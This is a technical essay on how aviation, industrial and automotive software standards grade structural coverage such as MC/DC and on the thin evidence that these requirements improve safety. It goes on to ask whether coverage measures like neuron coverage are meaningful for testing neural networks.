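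The incidents are a reason to think that 10⁻⁴ is too optimistic. The software of the Boeing 777, A330 and A320 computers was imperfect in Rushby's sense. If only one program in 10,000 were imperfect, three known cases would suggest that the industry had produced about 30,000 programs of this kind. That seems like a lot for a small industry, although there is no public count and each new version should perhaps be counted separately. The older of these programs also predate DO-178B, at least in part, so this is only a rough check.

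Rushby and colleagues later developed the idea in a way that needs much less extreme numbers. Let p be the probability that a program has no dangerous faults, and q the probability that it fails on a given flight if it does have one. The probability of n flights without a failure is:

P(no failure in n flights) = p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first doesn't change. If people can be 99% sure that a program has no dangerous faults, the chance that it never fails is at least 99%, even over a billion flights. This is a good answer to the puzzle about correctness and failure rates, because more evidence of correctness raises p, the minimum probability that the program never fails.

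It also fits how safety-critical projects work. Rushby and colleagues point out that nobody expects to find faults during the final checks on such software, and that finding them would cast doubt on how the company had developed it. On this view, the checks mainly serve to increase confidence that the software has no faults.

A figure of 99% may still be too low, because an aircraft has many important programs. If ten of them each had a 99% chance of being free of dangerous faults, independently of one another, there would be about a 90% chance that all ten were.

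Regulators also need some protection in case a program has a fault. There might be about 1,000 test flights before certification, far too few to infer much about the 10⁸ or 10⁹ flights that a successful aircraft type may make. Rushby and colleagues argue that regulators need only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If all goes well, the experience from those months justifies flying a larger fleet for the next six months, and so on. They call this "bootstrapping".

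This plausibly explains how regulators can reasonably approve new aircraft, but only if new software is introduced gradually. An update to an existing fleet can put new software on thousands of aircraft before anyone has much experience with it. The L104 software was on enough aircraft to require a worldwide recall.

The theory still needs a value of p for each level. Rushby and colleagues proposed estimating it by asking certifiers and by counting the programs that had never failed.

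### Level A and Level B compared

The best-known comparison between the levels comes from the UK Ministry of Defence, which had specialists examine aircraft software after it was developed. German (2003) reported the results in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*. Daniels identifies the aircraft as the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport.

The specialists used static analysis, which examines a program without running it. They looked, for example, for code that could never run, variables that the program might read before setting them, and differences between the code and its specification. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and included software for flight control, engine control, fuel management and anti-skid brakes. The specialists found "no significant difference" between Level A and Level B in the rate of what German calls anomalies.

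This counts against the view that MC/DC makes code noticeably cleaner. German took it to show that even the most extensive testing doesn't remove the anomalies that static analysis finds. The specialists also found surprising amounts of dead code at both levels. Structural coverage analysis is supposed to expose dead code, so either some teams hadn't properly followed up the gaps in coverage or the specialists defined dead code more broadly. For example, static analysis might count a calculation as dead if the program never uses the result, but a coverage tool would mark it as exercised.

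The comparison can't show that Level A software fails as often as Level B software. German gives no separate figures for the two levels and doesn't say how many programs were in each group. The comparison also counts anomalies rather than failures. Only about 1% of the anomalies had implications for safety, so Level A software could have had half as many of these as Level B, and the overall rates would have looked almost the same.

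The levels also apply to different kinds of software. If Level A programs were harder to write, equal anomaly rates might mean that the extra work had made up for the difficulty. A fair test would develop the same program to both levels. Daniels proposed a similar experiment in 2014.

Anomaly rates differed much more between programming languages than between software levels. Programs in C averaged between 26 and 167 anomalies per thousand lines, compared with 25 for Ada and 4 for SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for this kind of analysis. These figures have the same weakness as the comparison of levels, since a company that chooses SPARK may be unusually careful in other ways. Still, German's data alone would give a regulator more reason to ask about the language than about MC/DC.

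### When the requirements are wrong

Rushby concludes from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software are due to bad requirements and none to programming errors. Daniels is a little more cautious, saying that in most of the incidents in one published collection, the software correctly implemented unsafe requirements. Graydon and Holloway say only that some evidence points this way.

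This could mean that DO-178B works so well on coding errors that only errors in the requirements are left. Rushby leans towards this view and thinks the guidance is effective against implementation defects, though at great cost. It could also mean that reviews and ordinary testing would have removed nearly all the dangerous coding errors anyway, in which case MC/DC adds little. Accident reports can't settle the question, because they don't include faults that coverage analysis exposed before the first flight. Companies hold the records that could settle it but, as Rushby notes, don't publish them.

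Coding errors are also hard to distinguish from requirements errors. If a program doesn't protect a value against bit flips, one investigator might call that a coding error and another might call it a missing requirement. People who believe that DO-178B prevents coding errors have some incentive to call it a missing requirement.

Even so, the pattern limits what MC/DC can achieve. For Level A software to fail a hundred times less often than Level B software, the extra work would have to prevent 99% of the failures expected at Level B. If wrong requirements cause more than 1% of those failures, MC/DC can't do this even if it exposes every coding error. The incidents suggest that the share is far above 1%, although they may not be typical of Level B software, where coding errors could be more common.

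There are two reasonable defences of the levels. First, coverage gaps can help a team find missing requirements, though only for behaviour that somebody has already programmed. Second, the target rates apply to aircraft functions, so the software doesn't have to achieve them alone. Backup systems and pilots also stop faults from becoming accidents, as happened on the Boeing 777, so the low accident rate is partly due to things other than the software level.

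Rushby would put more effort into turning the aircraft's needs into software requirements. He mentions that the avionics company Rockwell Collins has found it useful to check software requirements automatically against safety properties. He also suggests a simple monitor that detects violations of the aircraft's safety requirements in flight and signals other systems to ignore the faulty software. Such a monitor could catch mistakes in the detailed software requirements as well as in the code, as long as the engineers got the safety requirements themselves right.

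## The evidence behind other safety software standards

Manufacturers of trains, cars and industrial machinery must also decide how much testing is enough. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles, has four automotive levels (ASILs), from A up to D. Like DO-178C, both standards call for more structural coverage at higher levels. If their committees had measured how much safety each criterion adds, aviation could use the results too. Critics have looked for such evidence since the 1990s and found very little.

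### How the standards grade coverage

Both standards list techniques in tables and grade each one at each level, usually as "recommended" or "highly recommended". Neither grade is quite a requirement, but a team that departs from IEC 61508's recommendations has to record the reason and justify it to the assessor.

Coverage is only one item in these tables. According to a summary by Parasoft, which sells testing tools, IEC 61508 highly recommends testing the boundaries between cases from SIL 2 upwards, but highly recommends MC/DC only at SIL 4. That order makes sense if programmers get boundary values wrong, such as by typing 10,000 feet instead of 1,000, more often than they combine conditions wrongly, but the grades aren't evidence that they do.

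For each level, the table below gives the strictest coverage criterion that aviation requires or that the other two standards highly recommend. The approximate failure rates come from *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020). The grades for cars come from *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (2019) and the software company Qt.

| Failures per hour | Aviation | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
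| 10⁻⁹ | Level A: MC/DC | | |
| 10⁻⁸ | | SIL 4: MC/DC | ASIL D: MC/DC |
| 10⁻⁷ | Level B: decision coverage | SIL 3: branch coverage | ASIL B and C: branch coverage |
| 10⁻⁶ | | SIL 2: statement coverage | ASIL A: statement coverage |
| 10⁻⁵ | Level C: statement coverage | SIL 1: entry points only | |

Branch coverage is close to decision coverage, so the standards put the criteria in the same order and at roughly the same levels. They differ in how much safer the software should be after each step. In aviation, the tolerable failure rate falls by a factor of 100 from Level B to Level A, where MC/DC is added. In IEC 61508, it falls by a factor of 10 from SIL 3 to SIL 4, where MC/DC becomes "highly recommended".

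Other requirements also change at each step, and the rates apply to whole safety functions, not just to software. *A cross-domain comparison of software development assurance standards* (Machrouh, Blanquart and colleagues, 2012) offered only tentative equivalences between industries. Even so, the mismatch suggests that the committees relied on judgement rather than measurements of what each criterion achieves.

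NASA's *SWE-219* requires 100% MC/DC for every safety-critical component, without grading the requirement by level, although projects can ask for exceptions. NASA defends this partly by listing other standards that require MC/DC, but the list contains mistakes. It includes Level B of DO-178B, which requires only decision coverage. It also describes IEC 61508 as a nuclear standard that requires MC/DC at SILs 1 to 3, but the standard only recommends it at those levels.

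Agreement between standards is weak evidence if the committees that write them consult each other's work. The second edition of IEC 61508 came out in 2010 and ISO 26262 in 2011, nearly 20 years after DO-178B, so both committees may simply have borrowed MC/DC from aviation.

### Requirements that nobody can check

Pfleeger, Fenton and Page criticised software standards in 1994 for lacking objective ways to assess compliance. Fenton and Neil (1998) went further in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*. They came across more than 250 standards and found no evidence that any existing standard improved software enough to justify its cost. They were more worried that committees generally wrote standards in a way that made it impossible to determine whether the standards were worth their cost.

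Fenton and Neil's main example was a draft of IEC 61508, then numbered IEC 1508. It required source code to be "readable, understandable, and testable", but developers couldn't tell from this what to do, and assessors had only their own opinion to go on. Fenton and Neil suggested versions of the readability requirement that anyone could check. For instance, an independent reviewer with a computer science degree and five years' experience of technical editing could spend at least three hours on each module and rate it from 0 to 4, with 3 as the pass mark.

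They stressed that an objective check of compliance doesn't show that complying does any good. For example, a tool can measure coverage without showing how much safer the software is. Pressing committees for requirements that are easy to check could even make this problem worse, by encouraging them to choose whatever is easy to count.

Fenton and Neil also compared software standards with the British safety standard for pushchairs. All 28 of its requirements were about the pushchair itself, and 11 concerned properties such as its safety in use. The UK's defence standard for safety-critical software had 115 requirements, none of which was about how the finished software performs. Of these, 88 were about the development process, 13 about resources such as people and tools, and 14 about internal features of the product.

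The comparison is a little unfair, because a laboratory can test a pushchair until it breaks, but nobody can run flight software for 3 billion hours before approving it. Fenton and Neil accept that assessors of new kinds of software have to make predictions. They object that IEC 1508 leaves these predictions implicit in its recommendations. For example, it highly recommends that an independent person validate the software at SIL 1, and an independent organisation at SIL 4. This makes sense only if validation by an outside organisation makes the software more likely to achieve SIL 4, but the standard doesn't explain how an assessor should estimate that likelihood.

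Their remedy was to break standards into "ministandards", each about one subject, such as the testing process. Researchers could then check whether projects that follow a ministandard more closely get more of the promised benefit, and at what cost. The experiments on MC/DC roughly do this, but they mostly count mutants caught rather than failures prevented.

### Asking for explicit claims and evidence

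An expert committee of the US National Research Council reached a similar view in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). It found very little information about how often software fails, which development methods work or whether certification helps. Some people claimed that critical software was extraordinarily dependable because its developers had followed a particular process. The committee called such claims "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". Ladkin (2005) had already pointed out that nobody had shown a reliable correlation between following a process and the quality of the software.

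The committee also questioned MC/DC. It inferred from the Ministry of Defence's comparison of Level A and Level B software that MC/DC does not significantly improve the chance of detecting serious defects, but the comparison cannot establish this. The committee cited the 1999 survey of the aviation industry, in which 59% of respondents said MC/DC rarely revealed errors and 12% said it never did. These opinions are hard to reconcile with the idea that MC/DC regularly exposes dangerous mistakes, though they may be mistaken, and even a rare error can be worth finding if it could bring down an aircraft.

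The committee's best evidence against a standard came from computer security, where attackers find new weaknesses often enough for researchers to count them. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products, has seven levels of assurance. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars having Windows 2000 evaluated at the fourth level, the highest that commercial products usually seek. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities even though it had not yet been evaluated. Microsoft attributed the improvement to fewer coding errors, after its developers had analysed likely threats and used static analysis tools. The evaluation didn't examine the software closely enough to find such errors.

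The case shows that an established and expensive standard can fail to deliver what its users expect, and that people may not notice until they count the results. Aviation has too few accidents for such a count. The case doesn't prove that the Common Criteria is useless, because it covers only one company's experience with two products, and a member of the committee had taken part in Microsoft's work. The weakness found in the Common Criteria also doesn't apply to DO-178C, because coverage analysis does examine the code.

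Thomas argued in *Unsafe Standardization* (2007) that standards should lead the industry to make safety claims it can support with credible evidence. In *Safety-Critical Systems* (2017), he concluded that there was "no evidential basis" for the way standards assign practices to levels. He doubted that following every practice for SIL 4 would reliably achieve even SIL 1, which allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Being 99% confident of meeting that rate would require about 460,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 50 years on a single machine.

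This is less of an obstacle for products that sell in large numbers. A hundred machines would need only about six months. Half a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would accumulate enough hours in two and a half years to test a rate of 10⁻⁸, roughly the figure for ASIL D. Carmakers could therefore, in principle, learn things about their levels that aircraft manufacturers can't. But these calculations assume that the software and how it is used don't change, and Thomas adds that people must correctly detect and record every dangerous failure. Carmakers would have trouble meeting each of these conditions, especially if investigators blame drivers for some of the software's mistakes.

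Knight (2012), in *A Standard for Standards?*, considers standards immensely beneficial but thinks that the committees that write them should have to meet a standard too. He complains that they usually write unclear text and don't define compliance. He proposes that independent experts review and sign each standard, and that others try it out before publication. He also wants each standard to last no more than five years and be free to read. At the time, DO-178C cost $290 and IEC 61508 cost $2,743.

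A trial before publication could reveal confusing requirements, but it couldn't show whether a standard prevents one failure in a billion hours. Wider participation might help more with the choice of requirements. *Collected stopgap measures* (Morgan, 2018) quotes an email in which Thomas complained that industry dominates the committees because few others can afford to take part.

### How anyone could tell whether a standard works

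On 13 May 2014, researchers, regulators and people from industry met at a workshop to discuss how to assess safety standards. Its organisers, Graydon and Holloway, regard relying on an untested standard as an experiment, because people build the software first and find out later whether it is safe. The experiment is unlikely to produce a clear answer if nobody plans what data to collect.

The participants first had to settle what it would mean for a standard to "work", and they came up with four possibilities:

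- It limits the uncertainty about whether software is safe or correct. This is what a regulator most needs to know, but it is very hard to test.
- It makes developers less likely to make certain known mistakes, or more likely to catch them. This is easier to test, but avoiding old mistakes may not be enough to make a new kind of system safe.
- It makes developers more competent, or keeps incompetent ones out of the industry.
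- It gives certifiers a means of demanding safer designs or of blocking unsafe systems.

MC/DC could succeed by one of these definitions and fail by another. If it rarely exposed dangerous faults, it would do little to limit uncertainty, but it might still discourage careless companies from building flight controls.

Researchers also have to decide whether to study correctness or safety. DO-178C is about correctness. ISO 26262 includes a process for assessing hazards, but only those caused by the failure of individual electronic systems. Graydon and Holloway point out that a carmaker's decision whether to fit electronic stability control may matter more for safety than how well its software follows the standard.

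Researchers could assess the text of a standard, the way companies apply it, or a particular "recipe" of methods that companies use to comply. The text is the easiest to assess, since one person can study it without access to confidential records, but it may not predict what companies do. Records of real projects would capture differences in interpretation, but they are hard to get. A study of a recipe, such as code reviews followed by tests that achieve MC/DC, would be useful to anyone who uses the same methods under a different standard. But researchers might credit the methods with an improvement that came from having outside auditors.

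The workshop discussed four strategies, which the following table applies to MC/DC:

| Strategy | Possible study of MC/DC | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the overall effect | Compare dangerous defects found in service in Level A and Level B software | The levels may apply to different kinds of software, and accidents are rare |
| Assess the parts separately | Test whether MC/DC exposes more faults than decision coverage | A method's value may depend on which other methods developers use |
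| Test a necessary condition | Ask assessors whether they agree on what counts as a decision | Agreement wouldn't show that the standard works |
| Look for past problems | See whether errors in logic became rarer after DO-178B introduced MC/DC | New systems may fail in new ways |

Each strategy needs data or people that researchers struggle to get. Companies worry that defect records they share would help competitors or be used in a lawsuit. Records from different companies may not be comparable, since one company may log every defect and another only those found after the first round of testing. Students are easy to recruit for experiments but may not work like professionals. Professionals have little time, so researchers can give them only small programs. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could anonymise company data, and that employers could let staff take part in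 experiments, just as they already let staff review technical papers.

### A proposed test of the levels

*Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (McDermid, 2014) proposed a way to test whether a standard's higher levels reduce uncertainty more than its lower ones. A researcher would write out the argument that the standard implies at each level, listing the evidence, the conclusion, why the evidence supports it, and anything that could undermine the argument. They would then look elsewhere in the standard for evidence that addresses each doubt. If the levels are valid, fewer or smaller doubts should remain at the higher ones.

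McDermid gives a short example, based on DO-178C, of an argument that requirements-based tests and MC/DC show that the software satisfies all its safety requirements. The reason given is that testing shows the software to be correct "under all path conditions". One doubt is that the program may depend on its data in more complicated ways, and another is that it may contain errors that appear only when it runs. Reviewers or a static analysis tool could address the doubt about runtime errors, but then someone has to consider whether the reviewers are competent or the tool is reliable.

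He suggests three versions of the study, from easiest to hardest: a review by experts, an experiment that might use students, and an analysis of company data. The first would indicate whether the others were worth doing. McDermid suspects that some standards, such as the European railway standard EN 50128, would fail.

DO-178C would probably pass the expert review too easily. Level A includes all the objectives of Level B and adds more, so experts would have little reason to think that Level A leaves more uncertainty. Passing the review wouldn't show whether MC/DC removes a lot of uncertainty or almost none. The result would also depend on the experts noticing bad reasoning, such as the idea that MC/DC covers "all path conditions". Company data would be much more informative, but they are the hardest to get.

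Researchers have made the most progress by studying standards on paper. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly (2013) reconstructed the argument behind the Common Criteria and found 121 issues, from vague wording to a failure to ask for evidence that would substantially increase confidence. This kind of review can therefore find problems in a standard that experts have revised several times, but the number of issues doesn't measure how insecure the certified products are.

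Holloway and Graydon's 2018 reconstruction of DO-178C came close to McDermid's first version because it compared the levels, but they often had to assume that the objectives were sufficient. Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019), in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, interviewed 18 experts who had worked with DO-178C or the Common Criteria. They wanted to identify the choices that designers of standards face, not to measure whether either standard works. The Ministry of Defence's comparison of Levels A and B resembles McDermid's third version, but it predates his proposal and measured anomalies in the code, not uncertainty about safety.

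### Why a standard may work without the best criteria

The benefits of a standard may have little to do with whether its criteria are the best. People who have to comply with it learn about methods they might otherwise never have used. Tuohey argues in *Lessons From Practices and Standards in Safety-Critical and Regulated Sectors* that a serious effort to comply brings improvements that companies would otherwise find hard to motivate. The National Research Council thought much of the benefit of DO-178B might come from the safety culture it encourages, including close attention to detail and a strong aversion to risk.

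The standard may also keep out companies that lack the necessary skills. Several people at the 2014 workshop thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without standards. If so, the standard matters mainly for other teams. A certifier who can refuse approval may also be able to persuade a company to change a dangerous design, even if the coverage requirement is unrelated to the danger.

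This argument supports a demanding standard with independent assessors well, but it supports MC/DC less well. Many other difficult requirements could train developers or discourage careless companies, and some might also find more faults for the same money. An expensive requirement may also keep out a competent company that is too small to afford it, while letting in a large, careless one.

Certifiers also have little power if companies can choose a lenient one. Ferreira and colleagues report the criticism that companies choose their own laboratories under the Common Criteria and may pick those that charge less or look less closely. An industry that copies MC/DC from aviation therefore doesn't automatically get the benefits of aviation's regulators or safety culture.

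### Safety cases as an alternative

A regulator can ask a company for a *safety case* instead of prescribing methods. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988 recommended this approach for the North Sea. The UK's defence safety standard also requires a safety case. Standards can combine safety cases with prescribed methods. ISO 26262, for example, specifies some of the evidence that the safety case must contain.

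The National Research Council recommended a broader version, called a dependability case, based on explicit claims, evidence and expertise. Developers could choose their own methods but would have to state exactly what they claimed and what they assumed about the system's surroundings.

For the spoilers, a team might claim that the panels rise if and only if the crew has armed them and at least one landing gear senses weight. 100% MC/DC would not be enough to support this claim, because four of the eight combinations might remain untested. Writing out the claim makes this obvious, and the team could easily test all eight. The team would also have to explain why the rule is right for the aircraft, which coverage can't show.

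A safety case can still be badly wrong. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long service history, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

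The Nimrod's problem was not in its software, and one bad safety case doesn't show that safety cases are worse than prescribed methods. But people asked to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. A coverage requirement is less prone to this bias, because a tool will report untested code whatever the team believes about the software's safety.

Safety cases are also hard to review. One proposal at the 2014 workshop was to investigate whether assessors have the skills and education to judge such arguments. Long arguments make the job harder, and *5 Criteria for Credibility* warns that it is dangerous if no single person understands the whole case. In a passage that Thomas quotes, the National Research Council suggests that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as constructing it.

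The evidence for safety cases doesn't seem to be any better than the evidence for prescriptive standards. The National Research Council said the parts of its approach had been used successfully for more than a decade. But it recommended the approach mainly because there wasn't enough data to favour any particular method, not because systems with safety cases had failed less often.

A safety case also can't make up for missing evidence about the methods it relies on. If a company cites MC/DC, someone still has to judge how much confidence it adds, and the experiments and service records give only a rough idea. The advantage of a safety case is that the company has to state this judgment openly, so a regulator can challenge it or ask for better evidence.

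## Whether structural coverage works for neural networks

The evidence for MC/DC is thin even for conventional software. Researchers have still tried to apply it, or measures modelled on it, to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than rules a programmer wrote.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds the results, usually with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples. Programmers still write the code that does the multiplying and adding, but the same code could run a network that finds runways and one that reads handwriting.

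### One input can run all the code

The core of that code is a loop that calculates each neuron's total and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Processing a single image runs this loop for every neuron. Some totals are positive and others negative, so the "if" is both true and false during that one run. Since the "if" has only one condition, MC/DC requires nothing more. One image could therefore achieve all the structural coverage that DO-178C requires at Level A, without showing whether the network would recognise other images.

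*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reported that, for most of the networks tested, one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) quotes the 100% figure without the words "for most". *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk for the avionics company Collins Aerospace, also describes 100% coverage of a network as too easy to reach, but cites no measurement. The figure therefore comes from one set of experiments, though the way the code works makes it plausible.

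Dmitriev and colleagues examined which of DO-178C's objectives a neural network could meet, assuming that its weights wouldn't change after installation. They treated the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, because a programmer can turn its arithmetic straight into code. On this reading, a team can easily meet the structural coverage objectives but learns little about the network by doing so. The team can't meet the objective that tests must cover the low-level requirements, because nobody can say what a particular weight is for or which test would check it.

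They also considered storing the weights in a data file, as developers do with configuration tables. DO-178C would then require developers to verify all the behaviour the file produces, which is practical for a short table but not for a large network.

Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet every objective at Level D. It can do so largely because Level D requires neither structural coverage nor tests of low-level requirements. From Level C upwards, a team would be unable to meet the objective for testing low-level requirements, but could meet the one for structural coverage with a single image. Carmakers would have the same difficulty with coverage, because ISO 26262 highly recommends MC/DC at ASIL D, and one image could be enough to achieve it for the code of a network that detects pedestrians.

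### Why coverage is informative for ordinary software

Measuring coverage is useful in aviation because engineers can usually find the reason for a gap and act on it. *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (Ashmore and Banks, 2021) attributes this to four features of ordinary software and argues that neural networks have none of them. The UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the research.

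| Feature of ordinary software | Situation with a neural network |
|---|---|
| The requirements are complete | People use networks for open-ended problems, for which nobody has accurate, complete, unambiguous and verifiable requirements |
| Engineers can break the requirements down into smaller ones | Some breakdown may be possible, but not to a level that a programmer could code from |
| Behaviour is closely linked to the structure of the code | The link between active neurons and behaviour is indirect, and people don't understand it well |
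| Engineers can measure coverage efficiently | Highly optimised hardware may not make the activity of individual neurons available |

The first two features are connected. Suppose a team needs a network to find the runway in a camera image. The team can require the network to do this in rain and at dusk, but can't specify which patterns of pixels count as a runway. If anyone could specify those patterns, the team might not need a network.

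The close link between structure and behaviour matters most. If no test of the spoiler program shows the right landing gear affecting the outcome, an engineer can see which term is unchecked and what it is for. When a neuron stays inactive in every test, the engineer can't see its purpose in the same way. The difficulty of measuring coverage is more of a practical obstacle. Engineers could run the network on slower, inspectable hardware, as long as they show that the two versions behave alike.

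Ashmore and Banks draw the contrast a little too sharply, because ordinary software often has incomplete or mistaken requirements too, as in the Warsaw overrun and the 737 MAX accidents. But once investigators understood those mistakes, engineers could write better requirements and trace them to particular lines of code, whereas they can't trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network in the same way.

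MC/DC also serves none of Rushby's three purposes when a team applies it to a network's code. It doesn't make the testing thorough, since one input may be enough to satisfy it. It doesn't force anyone to write detailed requirements, because the code has no branches for those requirements to match. It also doesn't expose unwanted functions. Suppose an attacker tampers with the training data so that the network misreads any image containing a certain sticker. This behaviour has no code of its own and depends on the same weights and loop as everything else the network does, so a coverage tool would report nothing unusual.

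### Counting neurons instead of lines of code

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring the network's neurons instead of its code. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold t for at least one test input. For a set of tests T:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for some input in T) / (all neurons)

A small network makes this concrete. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use one with two inputs, x and y, and two inner layers of three neurons each. The totals for the first layer are:

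- a1 = 4x + y
- a2 = −2y
- a3 = y − x

The network replaces any negative totals with zero and then works out the second layer:

- b1 = 2a1 − 7a2 + a3
- b2 = 3a1 + 6a2 − 5a3
- b3 = −a1 + 4a2 + 9a3

These are the totals for three inputs, before the network replaces the negative ones:

| Input (x, y) | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
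| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

With a threshold of zero, the first input covers four of the six neurons, or 67%, and the second covers the other two. Two tests therefore achieve 100% neuron coverage, although the network accepts any pair of numbers.

Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, describe several stricter measures. *K-multisection coverage* takes the range of each neuron's output during training and divides it into k equal sections:

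k-multisection coverage = (sections that the tests reach) / (k × number of neurons)

Suppose the output of a1 ranged from 0 to 1 during training and k is 5. The first two inputs in the table give outputs of 1 and 0, so they reach only two of the five sections of that range. *Boundary coverage* counts how often the tests push a neuron's output above its highest training value or below its lowest. *Strong activation coverage* counts only the cases above the highest value.

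Sun and colleagues modelled four criteria on MC/DC. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons feeding into it as its conditions. Their basic version, *sign-sign coverage*, applies to a neuron i in one layer and a neuron j in the next. Two inputs cover the pair if, between one input and the other:

- the total for i changes sign
- no other total in i's layer changes sign
- the total for j changes sign

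Zero counts as positive. When the input changes from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1), a1 changes from 0.4 to −1 while a2 and a3 keep their signs. In the next layer, b1 and b3 change sign. These two inputs therefore cover two of the nine pairs, a1 with b1 and a1 with b3. The other three criteria replace one or both of the sign changes with a change in value that the developer considers large enough.

Sun and colleagues say that sign-sign coverage provides evidence that one neuron independently affects another, but their example shows that it doesn't always do so. Unique-cause MC/DC keeps the other conditions fixed, whereas sign-sign coverage fixes only the signs of the other neurons. Between the example's two inputs, a2 rises from 0 to 2 without changing sign, because 0 counts as positive. Because b1 subtracts seven times a2, this change alone would take b1 from 0.8 to −13.2. If a2 had stayed at 0, b1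 would have fallen only to 0 and kept its sign, so the sign change that the criterion attributes to a1 was due to a2.

### How much the figure depends on the settings

Usman and colleagues measured how much coverage ordinary test sets achieve. They used 10,000 images to test ResNet20, which recognises objects in small photographs, and 7,386 simulated images to test TinyTaxiNet, which estimates how far an aircraft's nose is from the centre line of a runway.

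| Measure | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 67.7% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 14.0% | 52.9% |
| K-multisection coverage, k = 10 | 98.8% | 62.4% |
| K-multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | 71.2% | 43.5% |
| Boundary coverage | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 24.7% | 27.6% |
| Value-value coverage | 99.6% | 46.9% |

The same photographs cover all of ResNet20's neurons or 14% of them, depending on the threshold. A regulator could require 100% coverage, but would have no obvious reason to choose one threshold over another. For some measures, full coverage isn't desirable either. The low boundary coverage means the test images resemble the training images. To reach 100%, a team would need inputs that push each neuron's output outside its range in training, and many such inputs might never occur in service.

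Gaps in coverage are also hard to act on. About a third of TinyTaxiNet's neurons never exceeded zero in the tests. Engineers could look for images that activate these neurons or remove them, which Usman and colleagues suggest as a way to optimise a network. Removing them resembles deleting dead code, but the engineers have no requirement to check them against, and a neuron that stayed inactive in simulation might become active on a real runway.

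### Early experiments on finding errors

Most researchers have judged these measures by *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. The changes to an image can be too small for a person to notice.

Pei and colleagues searched for inputs that both raised neuron coverage and made several networks with the same task disagree. They used disagreement as the test oracle, because when the networks disagreed, at least one was probably wrong. They found thousands of errors in 15 networks. In one case, a driving network steered correctly to the left, but turned right and into a guardrail when the image was slightly darker. Their inputs achieved 34.4% more neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs.

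The search was clearly good at finding errors, but it optimised for disagreement and coverage together, so the results don't show how much coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that high neuron coverage alone may not expose many errors. Their main example also shows a limit of the measure. In it, an imagined network has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red, and mistakes a clown for a car because red noses are so rare. An ordinary face and a red car would activate both neurons, so neuron coverage wouldn't require a picture of a clown.

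Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tried to isolate the effect of coverage. They added a reward for spreading activity evenly across the neurons, which raises coverage, to two standard methods for creating adversarial examples. By varying the strength of the reward, they produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks that read digits, recognised objects or steered cars. Every suite had 100 images, so suite size couldn't explain any differences between them, as it can in many studies of ordinary code coverage.

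They then calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, for each combination of network, attack method and threshold. Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only 2 were strongly positive. Those 2 came from the same digit-reading network under the same attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of zero, the correlation for that network and attack was −0.67.

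Raising coverage also tended to make the images less realistic, and it could bias the networks' answers because some answers involve more active neurons than others. In one test with equal numbers of each digit, the network answered "8" for 45% of the images.

These results are good evidence against generating tests to maximise neuron coverage, but weaker evidence against using it to check existing tests. An attack that must also raise coverage has to meet two goals, so it may fool the network less often for that reason alone. The average success rate fell from 65% with no reward for raising coverage to 35% with the largest reward. Gay and colleagues found a similar difference between using MC/DC as a target and using it as a check. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they consider neuron coverage risky as the objective for generating tests, but not useless.

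Other researchers studied *robustness*, a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when its input changes slightly. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite preliminary work that found only a limited correlation between robustness and neuron coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies and reports that higher coverage did not always go with a better network.

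Some results were positive. Sun and colleagues generated tests for their MC/DC-inspired criteria and found adversarial examples in networks ranging from a few hundred neurons to millions. This shows that the criteria can guide a search for errors, but a regulator would also want to know whether test sets with higher coverage find more errors.

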